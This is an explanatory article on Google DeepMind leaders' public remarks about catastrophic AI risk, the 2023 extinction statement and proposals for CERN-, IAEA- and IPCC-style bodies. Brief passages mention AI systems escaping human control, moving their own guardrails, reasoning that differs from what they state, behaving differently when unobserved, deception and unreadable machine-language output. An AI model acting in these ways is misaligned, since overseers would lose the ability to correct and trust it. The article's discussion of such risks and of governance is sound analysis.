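# Public remarks by Google DeepMind leaders on catastrophic AI risk since 2023

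## The speakers, the company and the risks they mean

Google DeepMind is the artificial intelligence laboratory of Google, which is owned by Alphabet. It builds the Gemini models, which power Google's chatbot and a growing number of its other products. It is a frontier lab, meaning a company that builds some of the most capable AI models of its day. Since 2023 its leaders have said in public that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. They have said this while building advanced AI and competing hard with other frontier labs, chiefly OpenAI and Anthropic.

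Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Hassabis (2023) recalled in *Announcing Google DeepMind* that many people then thought of general AI as science fiction. The business plan was to solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. Investors "were quite confused", Hassabis said in a Stanford conversation that McDowell (2026) wrote up. Google bought the company in 2014.

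For nine years Google had two leading AI groups, DeepMind and Google Brain. On 20 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged them into Google DeepMind. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, gave the reasons in *Google DeepMind*, a note he published with Hassabis: the merger would "significantly accelerate" progress, and the new unit's research would help power Google's products. Hassabis told his staff that they needed to work faster. Both men also promised to build more safely and responsibly. Less than six weeks later Hassabis signed a statement that ranked AI extinction risk alongside nuclear war, so the tension between the warnings and the business was visible from the start.

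### The speakers

Hassabis has made most of the remarks. He was a chess prodigy, then a video game developer, then a neuroscientist, and he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins. He was chief executive of Google DeepMind from the merger until 5 August 2026, when he became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, described the move as formalizing a shift away from daily management. Any warning he gave after that date therefore came from someone no longer in charge of the lab.

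Hassabis's worries predate the AI boom, which counts against the theory that he adopted them to market it. In November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, he told the TIME journalist Billy Perrigo that he would advocate "not moving fast and breaking things". He compared some people in his field to experimentalists who do not realize they are holding dangerous material. Perrigo (2025) recounted that conversation in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, when the two met again.

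Koray Kavukcuoglu has run Google DeepMind's daily operations as senior vice president since 5 August 2026, and nobody there has held the title of chief executive since then. Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced the change to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai and oversees Gemini development. He was a research leader in 2023, when Hassabis made him head of the merged lab's scientific board, and he later became chief technology officer.

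Legg, the other founder still at the company, is its chief AGI (artificial general intelligence) scientist. In September 2026 he also became managing editor of the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays about AGI. Its other directors are Hassabis and James Manyika, Google's president of research, labs, technology and society.

Lila Ibrahim spent two decades at Intel, worked in venture capital and was chief operating officer of the online education company Coursera. She became DeepMind's first chief operating officer in 2018 with no formal background in AI, according to *Google DeepMind's chief AI exec started out detasseling corn in Indiana* (Royle, 2026). Earlier in 2026 she took another new post, chief AI readiness officer. Team4Tech's profile *Lila Ibrahim* says she leads teams that work with industry, schools, governments and civil society to prepare them for more capable AI. That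 work is separate from deciding when to release models.

### AGI and the words for disaster

Many of the warnings concern AGI, which the speakers say nobody has built yet. Hassabis uses the term to mean a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain. His test is whether an AI could have come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had in the 1900s. In mathematics, he would require the system to pose a problem worth solving, not just solve a hard one. He told Perrigo in April 2025 that other people have watered the term down, sometimes to raise money, while "our definition has been really consistent all the way through."

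Three weeks earlier, Google (2025) had announced a Google DeepMind safety paper that defined AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at *most* cognitive tasks. That is a much lower standard, and a system could meet it while still being far from able to come up with general relativity.

Legg deals with the problem by using a scale. "Minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI covers the whole human range, including rare achievements such as creating a new scientific theory or a symphony. Artificial superintelligence goes beyond full AGI. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* summarizes an interview in which he expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. Two people at the same lab can therefore give dates several years apart only because they mean different milestones. Hassabis's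 definition of AGI is close to Legg's full AGI.

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war, either because people use it to do harm or because they can no longer correct or stop it. Extinction risk is the part of catastrophic risk that involves humanity dying out. An engineered disease that killed a tenth of the world's population would be a catastrophe but not extinction. A speaker who worries a great deal about catastrophe may therefore still think extinction very unlikely.

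The term p(doom), which began partly as a joke, means a person's own probability that AI leads to extinction or a comparable disaster. Because "comparable" is vague, two people's figures may refer to different outcomes. Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out the human race*, cites two well-known estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks on which current AI is based, puts the odds of human extinction within three decades at 10% to 20%. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives a 25% chance that the future goes "really, really badly". Royle adds that Amodei means our existence, but the words she quotes do not go that far and carry no time limit. Hinton's estimate covers a narrower event in a fixed period. One person could hold both views, so the figures do not show that Amodei is more worried than Hinton.

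### Misuse and loss of control

Hassabis gives nearly the same answer every time he is asked what could go wrong with AI. In a CNN interview at the SXSW festival in London in June 2025, for example, he named the use of powerful AI by people who want to do harm and the lack of guardrails to keep sophisticated autonomous systems under control (Eadicicco and Stewart, *Google's DeepMind CEO has two worries when it comes to AI*).

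Misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause harm. The same model that helps a chemist find a medicine could help someone else find a poison, because much of the knowledge is the same. Hassabis asked on CNN how to keep powerful systems away from "bad actors" while letting everybody else do good things with them. He had told Perrigo in April that the bad actors range from individuals to rogue nations, and called the problem a really hard conundrum. It is hard partly because some developers publish their models for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its models. Hassabis pointed out that the whole world can then use those models for anything.

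Loss of control is the situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. It could happen even if the developer meant well and gave the system a reasonable task. Hassabis links the danger to autonomy, because people have fewer chances to notice a mistake when a system acts on its own for long stretches. He also links it to self-improvement, and told Perrigo that the guardrails have to be ones that a highly capable, self-improving system cannot move. Guardrails that work on today's model may not work on a later model that it helps to build.

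Misuse and loss of control require different remedies, and a lab could succeed at one and fail at the other. A developer can limit misuse by keeping the model on its own servers, checking who its customers are, and training the model to refuse certain requests. Very little of that helps against loss of control, because the developer may be the one running the system when things go wrong. Preventing loss of control requires research into what a model is doing internally, whether its stated reasoning matches its actual reasoning, and whether it behaves the same way when nobody is watching.

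The risks also differ in timing. In the essay launching the DeepMind Institute, Legg, Hassabis and Manyika listed cybersecurity and biological risks as current concerns, and loss of control as a potential problem of "future self-improving systems", according to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. Misuse does not require AGI under any definition, because a model can be good at breaking into computers even if it cannot develop new theories in physics.

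The autonomous systems that worry Hassabis are also what his company wants to sell, so the danger comes from its own product plans. In the same 2025 interviews, he told CNN about a "universal AI assistant" that would go everywhere with its user and handle daily chores. He told Perrigo that the lab was building agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks by themselves, because they would be more useful. He sees no contradiction in this, since he thinks the answer is to build such systems properly.

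The other complication is who counts as a bad actor. When Google bought DeepMind, Hassabis obtained a pledge that the lab's AI would never be used for military or weapons purposes. That pledge no longer stands, and Perrigo asked him whether he had compromised. Hassabis said he had not, because the world had become more dangerous, democratic values could no longer be taken for granted, and the lab needed to work with governments. He may be right, but his view of misuse excludes Google's own government customers, and someone who objects to Google's sales to the American and Israeli militaries would define misuse differently.

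Hassabis does not include job losses in his list of risks. He expects AI to change work a great deal and, on the whole, to create better jobs, though he told CNN that "we'll see if that happens this time."

### CERN, the IAEA and the IPCC

When Perrigo asked what kept him up at night, Hassabis first talked about international standards and cooperation, between countries and between companies, in the last steps before AGI. He then mentioned both dangers again. Whenever he or others try to describe that cooperation, they use three existing bodies as models.

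CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund and govern together. Scientists from many countries share its particle accelerators and publish what they find. Most of those countries could not afford to build such accelerators alone.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material into weapons. It cannot punish a country that cheats, but it can report the case to the UN Security Council.

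The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) brings together scientists who assess the published research on climate change and report on what is known and how certain it is. It doesn't do its own research or tell governments what to do, though governments approve the summaries of its reports line by line.

### How much weight a remark can bear

Google DeepMind's leaders have made their remarks in very different settings, which affects how much weight each remark deserves. It matters more whether the speaker says the same thing to different audiences over time, and whether saying it requires any sacrifice. Hassabis has repeatedly warned of two dangers, misuse and loss of control. He named both to TIME in April 2025, to CNN in June, and again at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, as Mugglehead's *Google DeepMind CEO warns of peril should we lose control of AI* reports. But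 these warnings require little sacrifice, because a company can repeat them all year without delaying a single product.

Signing a text that somebody else drafted is a deliberate act, and the signatory cannot later blame a reporter for the wording. The 2023 extinction statement is the main example. But a text that hundreds of people can sign has to be short and broad, so a signature shows only the minimum that a person believes, not their reasons, how likely they think the risk is, or what they intend to do.

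An essay is better evidence of what someone thinks than a short interview, because the author has room to explain and has chosen every word. An omission that would mean little in a five-minute interview therefore matters more in an essay. Hassabis wrote in a July 2026 essay that experts disagree about the risk. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, complained that Hassabis had glossed over what they disagree about, namely whether the chance of total catastrophe is about 5% or at least 50%. The forum post *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* collects this and similar objections. An essay also reflects its author's views more than the employer's. The DeepMind Institute, which hosts Hassabis's essay on its site, tells readers not to take its pieces as Google's official view.

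Prepared speeches fall somewhere between essays and interviews. The speaker has planned the words, but for one audience on one day. Most people learn of the speech through a journalist's paraphrase, which can easily change "could" to "will", so a full transcript or recording is much more reliable.

Journalists choose the subject of an interview, and editors cut the result. CNN spoke to Hassabis a week after Amodei had warned that AI might wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs, so its story is largely about what Hassabis does not fear. TIME marks Perrigo's conversation with him as condensed. But interviews also allow follow-up questions. When Perrigo asked for the worst case, Hassabis gave the two dangers. Perrigo objected that this was not a worst case, and Hassabis then talked about AI systems that find toxins instead of cures before moving on to international standards. He never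 described human extinction, though he had signed a warning about it two years earlier. That omission became clear only after the second question, and it can be read as evasion or as a scientist's reluctance to speculate.

Social media posts give the speaker's own words and an exact date, so they help establish when someone took a position. They are poor evidence of what the position commits anyone to, because people leave out conditions first when space is short. For instance, a post welcoming a rival's proposal may be a promise to follow it or just politeness.

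## The 2023 statement on extinction risk

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global ..." More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it by then, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among them.

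In a short preface to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers said they wanted to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks, which people find hard to do, and to let everyone know how many experts were worried. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that even people in the field believed there were only "a handful of doomers", when many more shared doubts in private. He called the statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders.

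Hendrycks kept the statement short on purpose, because people who agree that AI is dangerous often disagree about how it is dangerous and what to do about it. A list of 30 proposed measures would have given each of them something to object to. The center first showed the sentence to a few well-known researchers, including Hinton, who had left Google that month so he could speak freely. The statement then reached the big labs, where some employees signed it.

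### Who signed from Google DeepMind

Hassabis's name is third on the list, after Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks. Legg and Ibrahim also signed, as did Suleyman, who was by then running a different company, Inflection AI. All three founders of DeepMind therefore signed the statement. As of October 2024, at least 64 people on the list gave DeepMind or Google DeepMind as an employer.

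The signatories from Google DeepMind included both safety researchers and people in other roles. Rohin Shah and Geoffrey Irving, who signed, both led teams working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. David Silver, one of the scientists behind the Go-playing system AlphaGo, also signed, as did the lab's chief information security officer and a director of product management.

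Signatures are patchier further up the company. Manyika signed, but Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the lab day to day, and Pichai, to whom he reports, do not appear to have made even this small public commitment. Neither is among the hundreds of names that the center displays. The list opens with its most famous names, so Google's chief executive would very likely be near the top if he had signed. Their absence does not show that they disagree with the statement, since many people never sign open letters.

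### What the sentence leaves open

The signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should rank high among the world's priorities. They did not have to name a probability, only to think that the risk was above zero. A very small chance is enough to justify the ranking, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people equals eight million deaths on average. Hassabis and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, both signed, although Yudkowsky is close to certain that AI will end in disaster and Hassabis expects it to go well if developers have time to do the work properly. Mallaby (2026) describes both views in *The Infinity Machine*, a biography of Hassabis.

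The statement also doesn't specify a cause of extinction. The center sorts AI's dangers into eight categories, including AI-designed chemical weapons and artificial minds that evolve past human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023). A signatory could have had any of these in mind, so Hassabis's signature doesn't show whether he feared misuse or loss of control more in 2023, or how soon he thought either might happen.

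The statement also doesn't require anyone to act. A government could read "global priority" as a reason to regulate AI companies, while an AI company could read it as a job for governments and carry on as before. In *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, the journalist David Meyer (2023) argued that this was the attraction for people like Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. He thought the statement talked up the power of the technology while "avoiding any concrete actions that could limit the A ..."

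Hendrycks went much further than the statement in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), where he called for guardrails, new institutions and the same level of effort that the world has put into avoiding nuclear war. Hassabis and the others signed only the one-sentence statement.

### The letter they did not sign

Ten weeks earlier, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, had called on all labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked for a pause that was public and verifiable and included all key actors, and for governments to impose one if the labs could not arrange it quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that developers followed them.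 The letter eventually drew more than 31,000 signatures.

Hassabis told Mallaby that he refused to sign the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause. Legg and Ibrahim are missing from the sample of prominent signatories that the institute published in May 2023, and the Los Angeles Times reported that no executives from the major AI companies had backed the letter. The sample includes three DeepMind researchers: Victoria Krakovna, who is also a co-founder of the institute, Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar. All three also signed the May statement, still as DeepMind employees. DeepMind staff could evidently support a pause in public, but this was harder for a chief executive, who would have had to carry it out.

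Somewhat ironically, the letter's footnotes cite a TIME article about Hassabis urging caution as evidence that the labs themselves acknowledge the danger. Nine days after the letter's date, Mollman (2023) reported in *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* that Pichai would not commit Google to a pause either.

Hassabis's main objection was practical. He told Mallaby that only the people who signed would stop, but a useful pause would have to cover the whole world, including China, and somebody would have to monitor it. He also thought a pause could do harm because chips and data centers would keep improving, so many more people would have the computing power to build dangerous systems when it ended. By contrast, today's race has only a few leaders, who know each other.

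This is a reasonable argument against a voluntary pause, but a weaker one against the pause the letter proposed. The letter's signatories had asked for a verifiable pause that included all the key actors, and for governments to step in. Hassabis was right that they had no way of getting these things quickly. His point about chips is weaker because he imagined a ten-year moratorium, while the letter's minimum was six months, in which hardware improves much less.

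The May statement dropped the March letter's demand for a pause, and the lab chiefs signed it. Meyer noted that Altman had criticized the March letter for lacking technical nuance, but then signed the May statement, a single sentence with hardly any. A pause might have been expensive for Google, which was trying to catch up with OpenAI, while the May statement didn't require it to do anything.

### Why Hassabis signed

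Hassabis told Mallaby that he "thought long and hard" before signing and would have liked a second sentence about the benefits of AI. He signed because he wanted credible people to oppose the idea that there was no risk at all.

Hassabis was arguing against Yann LeCun in particular. LeCun, then the head of AI research at Meta, had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio, but he did not sign the statement. By Hassabis's account, LeCun argues that there must be a safe way to build AI, and therefore we will build it that way. Hassabis grants that a safe way may exist and that control could turn out to be easier than people expect. But he objects that nobody yet knows what the safe way is, and that if LeCun found it, nothing would stop half the world from building AI some other way.

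On this account, Hassabis signed the statement to influence a public debate. If someone then cited LeCun to show that there was nothing to discuss, Hassabis could point to Hinton, Bengio, Amodei and himself as signatories. He thinks it worked and helped open the conversation with governments.

It also makes sense of his remark to the Guardian in October 2023 that he was not in the "pessimistic camp", made in an interview in which he proposed international bodies to oversee AI. He told Mallaby he was a "cautious optimist", who suspects that the risk is significant but expects things to go OK as long as there is enough time. This view is consistent with the statement, just as most people think nuclear war is unlikely this year and still want governments to work hard at preventing it. The difficulty is that his optimism depends on having enough time, and his own lab is one of the few that set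 the pace.

Mallaby's book came out almost three years after the statement, so some of this explanation may be hindsight. But the cautious optimism was already present in the Guardian interview, only five months after the statement.

### Was it marketing?

Critics were already attributing such warnings to self-interest before the statement was published. In March, Brian Merchant, a technology columnist at the Los Angeles Times, wrote that "apocalyptic doomsaying" serves a marketing strategy for someone in Altman's position. He reasoned that businesses will want to buy a product that might end the world because it must be very powerful. An essay in Undark, a science magazine, extended the charge to AI scientists, arguing that they can make their work look important by convincing the public that it could end human existence.

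Other critics suspected that the companies wanted laws that favored them. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz complained that the center's funding was opaque and wondered whether the campaign was connected to AI executives' calls for regulation. Social media companies had also asked for rules, then were consulted when governments wrote them. LeCun later accused Hassabis and other AI chiefs of "massive corporate lobbying" to keep AI in the hands of a few big companies. Hassabis denied that his company was seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the firms they are supposed to restrain, according to NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*.

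One reply is that many signatories did not stand to profit from the warning. Hinton had just resigned from Google, and the environmentalist Bill McKibben and the philosophers and infectious disease specialists on the list have no AI companies. Their support shows that a person can believe the warning without profiting from it, but it is little evidence about Hassabis, who did stand to profit.

His long record is more relevant, but it could reflect either sincere worry or salesmanship. HeraldNet's *We should worry more about AI’s creators than AI itself* reports that Hassabis and Legg spoke openly about the existential threat when they first asked investors such as Peter Thiel for money, more than a decade before the statement. The column treats this as an early success for "paradoxical propaganda", because they got the money. But two sincerely worried founders would have done the same, and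 talk of extinction would have been an odd sales technique to invent when most people thought general AI was science fiction. Still, the founders learned early that such talk would not scare investors away.

The marketing theory fits the rest of the industry less well. If fear of extinction sold AI, Meta and Nvidia would probably spread it too. But Meta's leaders did not sign the statement, and Jensen Huang told the New Yorker in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology. His company, Nvidia, makes most of the chips for training large models and has profited enormously from the boom.

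In 2024 Google opposed a California bill, SB 1047, that would have imposed binding safety rules on the developers of the largest models. This weakens the theory about friendly laws, because a company that wanted to be regulated would probably have welcomed the bill, unless it only wanted rules it could write itself. Google's opposition doesn't make it look good, but it fits a less conspiratorial reading, in which people like Hassabis mean what they say and the company follows its commercial interests anyway.

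Private remarks from before 2023 would help show whether the leaders' warnings were sincere or a form of marketing, because private remarks don't advertise anything. Hendrycks's claim that some leaders had voiced their fears only behind closed doors points toward sincerity, though he organised the statement and so is not a neutral witness. If the warnings were marketing, they should become more prominent before a launch or a share sale, and less prominent once they start to frighten customers. The best evidence of sincerity would be a sacrifice, such as holding back a model while a rival was ahead or supporting a law that would slow Google down. On the day the statement came out, Goudarzi (2023) asked in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists why people who fear AI keep releasing and improving it, given that it is not a natural disaster like a tsunami.

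### Was it a distraction?

Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, objected to both the subject of the warning and its motive. In her view, "AI bros" were shouting about a monster so that nobody would look at data theft, wasted energy, biased systems and the pollution of public information. Meyer made a milder version of the point. He wrote that social media has frayed society without killing everyone, and that he worried more about AI doing similar damage, which the statement does not mention, than about extinction. The Undark essay predicted that the practical result would be vague white papers, workshops and donations to computer science labs, and argued that reversing the harm AI was already doing to jobs, equality and the environment would take far more.

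Hendrycks had anticipated this objection in the press release, where he wrote that it was crucial to deal with the harms people were already suffering, and that society also needed to prepare for worse ones, since few people had thought about pandemics before COVID-19. McKibben had the most to lose if a new danger drew attention away from climate change. When Meyer asked him about this, he said he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might act in time on one of these problems.

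Bender and Meyer are right that the sentence does not mention present harms. Nobody could have known on the day of publication whether it drew attention away from them, because finding out would require comparing news coverage, research money and legislation on matters like bias and disinformation before and after May 2023. One document can address both kinds of concern. The March letter covers propaganda, job losses and legal liability for harm as well as loss of control, but it runs to several hundred words and contains demands that the lab chiefs would not accept.

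### Where the signatories stood in 2026

In January 2026 the Center for AI Safety still listed Hassabis, Legg and Ibrahim as signatories. That is weak evidence of their current views, because leaving a name on a web page takes no effort, and their remarks later in the year are more informative. In August, Ibrahim put the odds of extinction at "not zero" in a Fortune (2026) article that also mentioned her signature. In July, Hassabis went well beyond the 2023 statement by calling for a US watchdog with the power to screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Legg co-wrote the essay launching the DeepMind Institute. The essay mentions loss of control as a potential problem of future systems, which is milder than the statement he signed in 2023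 but does not contradict it.

Some people also still suspect that such warnings are marketing, even though Wong (2025) found the industry's apocalyptic voices "harder to dismiss" than before in the Atlantic article *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had also signed the 2023 statement, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. He added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Many people saw his post as either a public relations disaster or calculated fear marketing, weeks before a share sale that could value the company at $2 trillion, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). It would be unusual marketing, since few companies try to attract investors by admitting that they don't know how to control their product.

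## Calls for institutions like CERN and the IAEA

The 2023 statement contained no proposed remedies. Hassabis suggested several about five months later in an interview with the Guardian, a week before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park (Milmo, 2023, *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*). He wanted to begin with "something like the IPCC", which would produce scientific reports, and build up from there. He hoped to eventually see "a Cern for AI safety" that would do international research, and then "maybe", "one day", an equivalent of the IAEA that would audit AI. He conceded that none of these comparisons was "directly applicable", but he thought the existing institutions held valuable lessons.

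The order makes political sense. A body like the IPCC would require little more from governments than some scientists' time, while one like CERN would require their money and one like the IAEA would require them to let inspectors in.

### How the proposal changed

Hassabis has called for institutions like CERN and the IAEA since 2023, but what he wants these institutions to do has changed. *AGI by 2035?* (Ibon, April 2025) reported that he was calling for a CERN-style hub for AGI research and a body like the IAEA to monitor and control development. It does not quote him on this, so the wording may be Ibon's. In 2025 Hassabis also spoke of a "technical UN" that would sit above both.

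At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if all his rivals agreed to one. He said he thought he would. He said he had always dreamed that the field would collaborate "in a scientific way" as AGI came close, and he again spoke of an "international CERN equivalent for AI" for the final steps. Robert Wright quoted the exchange in his newsletter, and *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reprints it.

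The CERN-like institution proposed in 2023 would have studied how to make AI safe while companies continued building it. Under the 2026 proposal, scientists would take the last steps to AGI together. That is a much bigger request, especially of Google. The company might lose some researchers to a safety institute and have to give it some access to its models, but a joint AGI project would require Google to share or give up the AGI it is racing to build.

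By mid-April 2026 Hassabis had also described his proposed equivalent of the IAEA in more detail, on a podcast with the investor Harry Stebbings that Versolexis transcribed. Stebbings asked what he would do for AI safety if he could do anything. Hassabis said he wanted an international body, "maybe similar to the atomic agency", that would receive test results from national AI safety institutes, which are government bodies, such as Britain's, that test advanced models. Researchers would help choose the tests, which would look for undesirable traits such as deception. He also thought that models should not produce output in a machine language that people cannot read.

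A model that passed would get something like a Kitemark, the British quality mark for products. He had already suggested a Kitemark to the Guardian in 2023, when he imagined 1,000 or even 10,000 tests.

### What DeepMind's own researchers had written

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) examined much the same set of institutional models three months before the Guardian interview. It described four possible institutions and acknowledged the weaknesses of each. Three of its eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind, and the others included Bengio and Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI.

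| Institution | Existing models | Job | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | IPCC | Build scientific agreement on risks and opportunities | Little research to assess; political interference |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | IAEA, International Civil Aviation Organization | Set safety standards, help countries adopt them, possibly check compliance | Slow procedures; countries may not join; hard to decide which systems to cover |
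| Frontier AI Collaborative | Gavi (the vaccine alliance), the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Give more countries access to advanced AI | May spread dangerous technology; access alone may not help poor countries |
| AI Safety Project | CERN, the ITER fusion project | Do safety research on a large scale | Labs may not share their models; may draw safety researchers away from the labs |

Hassabis's proposals have no obvious counterpart to the Frontier AI Collaborative, which may be the addition they most need. The IAEA's help with peaceful nuclear technology gives countries a reason to accept its inspections. Ho and colleagues suggested a similar bargain, in which countries that accepted strict rules would get access to advanced AI. But a model capable enough to make the rules worth accepting would probably also be capable enough to misuse.

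Ho and colleagues describe a version of CERN in which scientists do safety research and do not build AGI, so their paper supports Hassabis's 2023 remarks much better than his remarks at Davos. They say only that it "remains to be seen" whether even this narrower project is the best way to make progress.

### A panel like the IPCC

An IPCC for AI would be the easiest of these institutions to set up, because governments would only have to nominate experts, who would not need inspection powers. Suleyman and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had called for such a panel a week before Hassabis did. The Guardian reported that British officials also liked the idea but apparently thought the panel should come under the United Nations.

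It has also come closer to happening than the other proposals. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, and the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025.

The analogy with the IPCC is weak partly because a panel on AI would have less evidence to assess. Ho and colleagues pointed out that 234 scientists from 66 countries drew on 14,000 papers for a recent IPCC assessment, while research on the risks of advanced AI was scarce. Companies also hold much of the information people most want about the frontier models they build, and a panel that reads published work will learn of it late or never. Government-nominated experts would also find it harder to resist political pressure without an established discipline like climate science behind them.

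The other is speed. The IPCC takes years to complete each full assessment, while a frontier model is out of date within a year. Ho and colleagues therefore thought smaller, less formal panels might do better, although governments might find them easier to ignore.

Climate change is a discouraging precedent, as Hassabis has acknowledged. He told the Guardian that the world had taken too long to respond to global warming and could not risk the same delay with AI. In 2025 he told Perrigo that he did not expect collective action to come quickly enough to do anything meaningful about the climate, which he thought only new technology would solve. The IPCC has existed since 1988, so by his account a panel can get the science right for decades without producing an adequate response. That is a good reason to want more than a panel, though it doesn't make the next steps easier.

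### A CERN for AI

Brundage explains in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that the basic idea is for many countries and companies to pool their resources in a single civilian AI project, which might have several sites. Chatham House, a London think tank on international affairs, has looked at a version that would study safety. This version would need its own data centers, steady public funding, and privileged access to the companies' best models and training data.

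Chatham House cites several arguments from supporters of a CERN-like institution for AI. One is that companies may not spend enough on things that benefit everybody, such as good safety tests and auditing tools. Another is that the institution would give scientists who want to work on advanced AI for the public an alternative to big technology companies. Ian Hogarth, the chair of Britain's AI Safety Institute, wants researchers to work in a controlled setting without a profit motive.

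CERN's founders had an easier task in 1954 because their countries needed to share the cost and nobody was trying to profit from particle physics. Several companies can afford to build frontier AI and are already doing it. The case for joining a similar institution for AI therefore has to rest on safety, and every company would worry about what it was giving away to its rivals.

A safety laboratory would depend on those companies too. Chatham House notes that the laboratory probably wouldn't own the most capable models, so it would know only what the companies told it unless a law made them share safety information, as aerospace companies must. Its scientists might also lose touch with the newest systems by working outside the labs that build them. Ho and colleagues suggested that some researchers could work in both places.

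Access also creates a security problem. A researcher with full access to a model might copy it, and even one who can only query it might learn enough to imitate it. Ho and colleagues thought that careful design could reduce the danger. Scientists can write safety tests while the model stays on the company's servers. Those who study a model's inner workings need its weights, the numbers that training produces, but can often use an older model. These measures address the problem fairly well for a safety institute.

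It doesn't help much with a CERN that builds AGI. The staff would have to work on the newest and most dangerous system, because building it would be the project's purpose. CERN is also known for publishing openly, which Hassabis should not want for AGI, given his fear of bad actors. A secret, heavily guarded laboratory would suit his purpose better, but it would be much less like CERN. And unless the members stopped their own frontier work, the joint project would just be another competitor.

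Each CERN member state has one vote on its council, which decides by simple majority. Chatham House likes this arrangement because it prevents any one country from taking over. For the same reason, the United States, which has most of the leading Western labs, might never accept it. China has most of the other leading labs, and Chatham House doubts that a body like CERN would be as easy to found today as it was after the Second World War.

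Money and time may be smaller problems. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers spent a decade on CERN's main accelerator, but an AI laboratory can add computer chips in batches and start work with the first batch. Chatham House considers a CERN for AI credible for some safety research, but warns that it could be too expensive, too cumbersome or unnecessary. It adds that a laboratory could easily miss the risks that appear only once people use a system.

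### The European project with the same name

In Europe, "CERN for AI" usually means something quite different. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has called for one, and *Building CERN for AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, sets out a plan. The institution would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years. Its initial members would be EU and European Economic Area countries, along with partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada.

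The institution's purpose is partly safety, since it would work on AI that people can trust. But CFG also wants it to make Europe richer and less dependent on foreign technology from the first day. It would work closely with private companies and might one day advance the state of the art.

Hassabis wants those leading AI development to stop competing as they approach AGI, while CFG wants Europe to start competing before it is too late. CFG's plan would leave out the United States and China at first, though it allows for more members later. A European project might well produce useful safety research, but it might also give American and Chinese labs another rival. A European politician's endorsement of a CERN for AI is therefore not evidence of support for Hassabis's proposal.

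### An IAEA for AI

The IAEA checks physical material. A nuclear bomb requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and very hard to produce. Most countries have promised by treaty not to build such weapons and to declare their nuclear material. Inspectors measure, seal and film the material so that they will notice if any disappears.

A trained AI model is a file of weights, which a thief can easily copy while leaving the original in place. Once copies exist in several countries, an inspector has no realistic way of finding them all.

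Computing power is the closest equivalent to uranium in AI. Companies train frontier models on huge numbers of specialized chips in large data centers, and only a few countries make those chips. Ho and colleagues thought that inspectors could use these facts to detect big training runs, and that automated monitoring might let them check the runs without learning a company's secrets. Inspectors would do best to catch a dangerous project during training, because running one copy of a finished model takes far fewer chips.

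An agency modeled on the IAEA would find it harder to monitor AI training over time. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train now would cost $10 million in two years and $1 million in four. Nuclear inspectors have not had to deal with such a rapid fall in costs. The agency would have to monitor ever smaller data centers or accept that many people could train models as dangerous as those of a year earlier.

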